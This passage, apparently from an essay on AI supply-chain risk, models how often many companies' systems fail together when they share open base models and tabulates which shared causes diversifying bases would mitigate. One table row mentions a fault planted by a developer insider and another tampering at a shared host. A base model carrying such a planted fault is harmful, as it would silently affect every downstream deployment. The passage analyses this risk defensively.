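Shorthill and colleagues use a version of the beta-factor model that allows several shared causes, each with its own β. Suppose again that five companies' systems each fail 1% of the time, and that 6% of these failures come from faults in the base model and 4% from causes common to all base models, such as gaps in the web data that every developer uses. These figures are invented, but the two shares add up to the earlier β of 0.1.

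If all five companies use the same base, the chance that they all fail together is one in 1,000. If three use one base and two use another, a fault in one base no longer affects all five, and the chance falls to about one in 2,500. Adding a third, fourth and fifth base makes almost no further difference, because almost all the remaining risk comes from causes common to every base.

If five companies are split between two base models instead of all using one, a fault in either base affects two or three companies instead of five. But there are two bases that can go wrong, so the average number of companies affected stays the same. The second base limits the size of each failure, which is valuable if people can switch to a system that still works.

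It also matters where the extra bases come from. Choosing among Qwen models protects against fewer things than choosing among developers does.

| Shared cause | Several bases from one developer | Bases from several developers |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in one model's weights | Helps | Helps |
| Fault planted by someone inside the developer | May not help | Helps |
| Gap in one developer's training data | Helps little | Helps |
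| End of a developer's open releases | Does not help | Helps |
| Trait passed on through AI-written text | Helps partly | Helps partly |
| Flaw in data or methods that all developers use | Does not help | Does not help |
| Outage or tampering at the shared host | Does not help | Does not help |

More base models would also not help corrections reach existing copies. They could make that problem worse, since each developer would have to find and fix its own faults, and companies that used several bases would have to follow more developers' announcements. A notification system on Hugging Face would be a cheaper improvement. When someone reports a fault in a base model, the site could warn everyone who has declared it as the parent of their own model, though the warning would miss undeclared derivatives and private copies.
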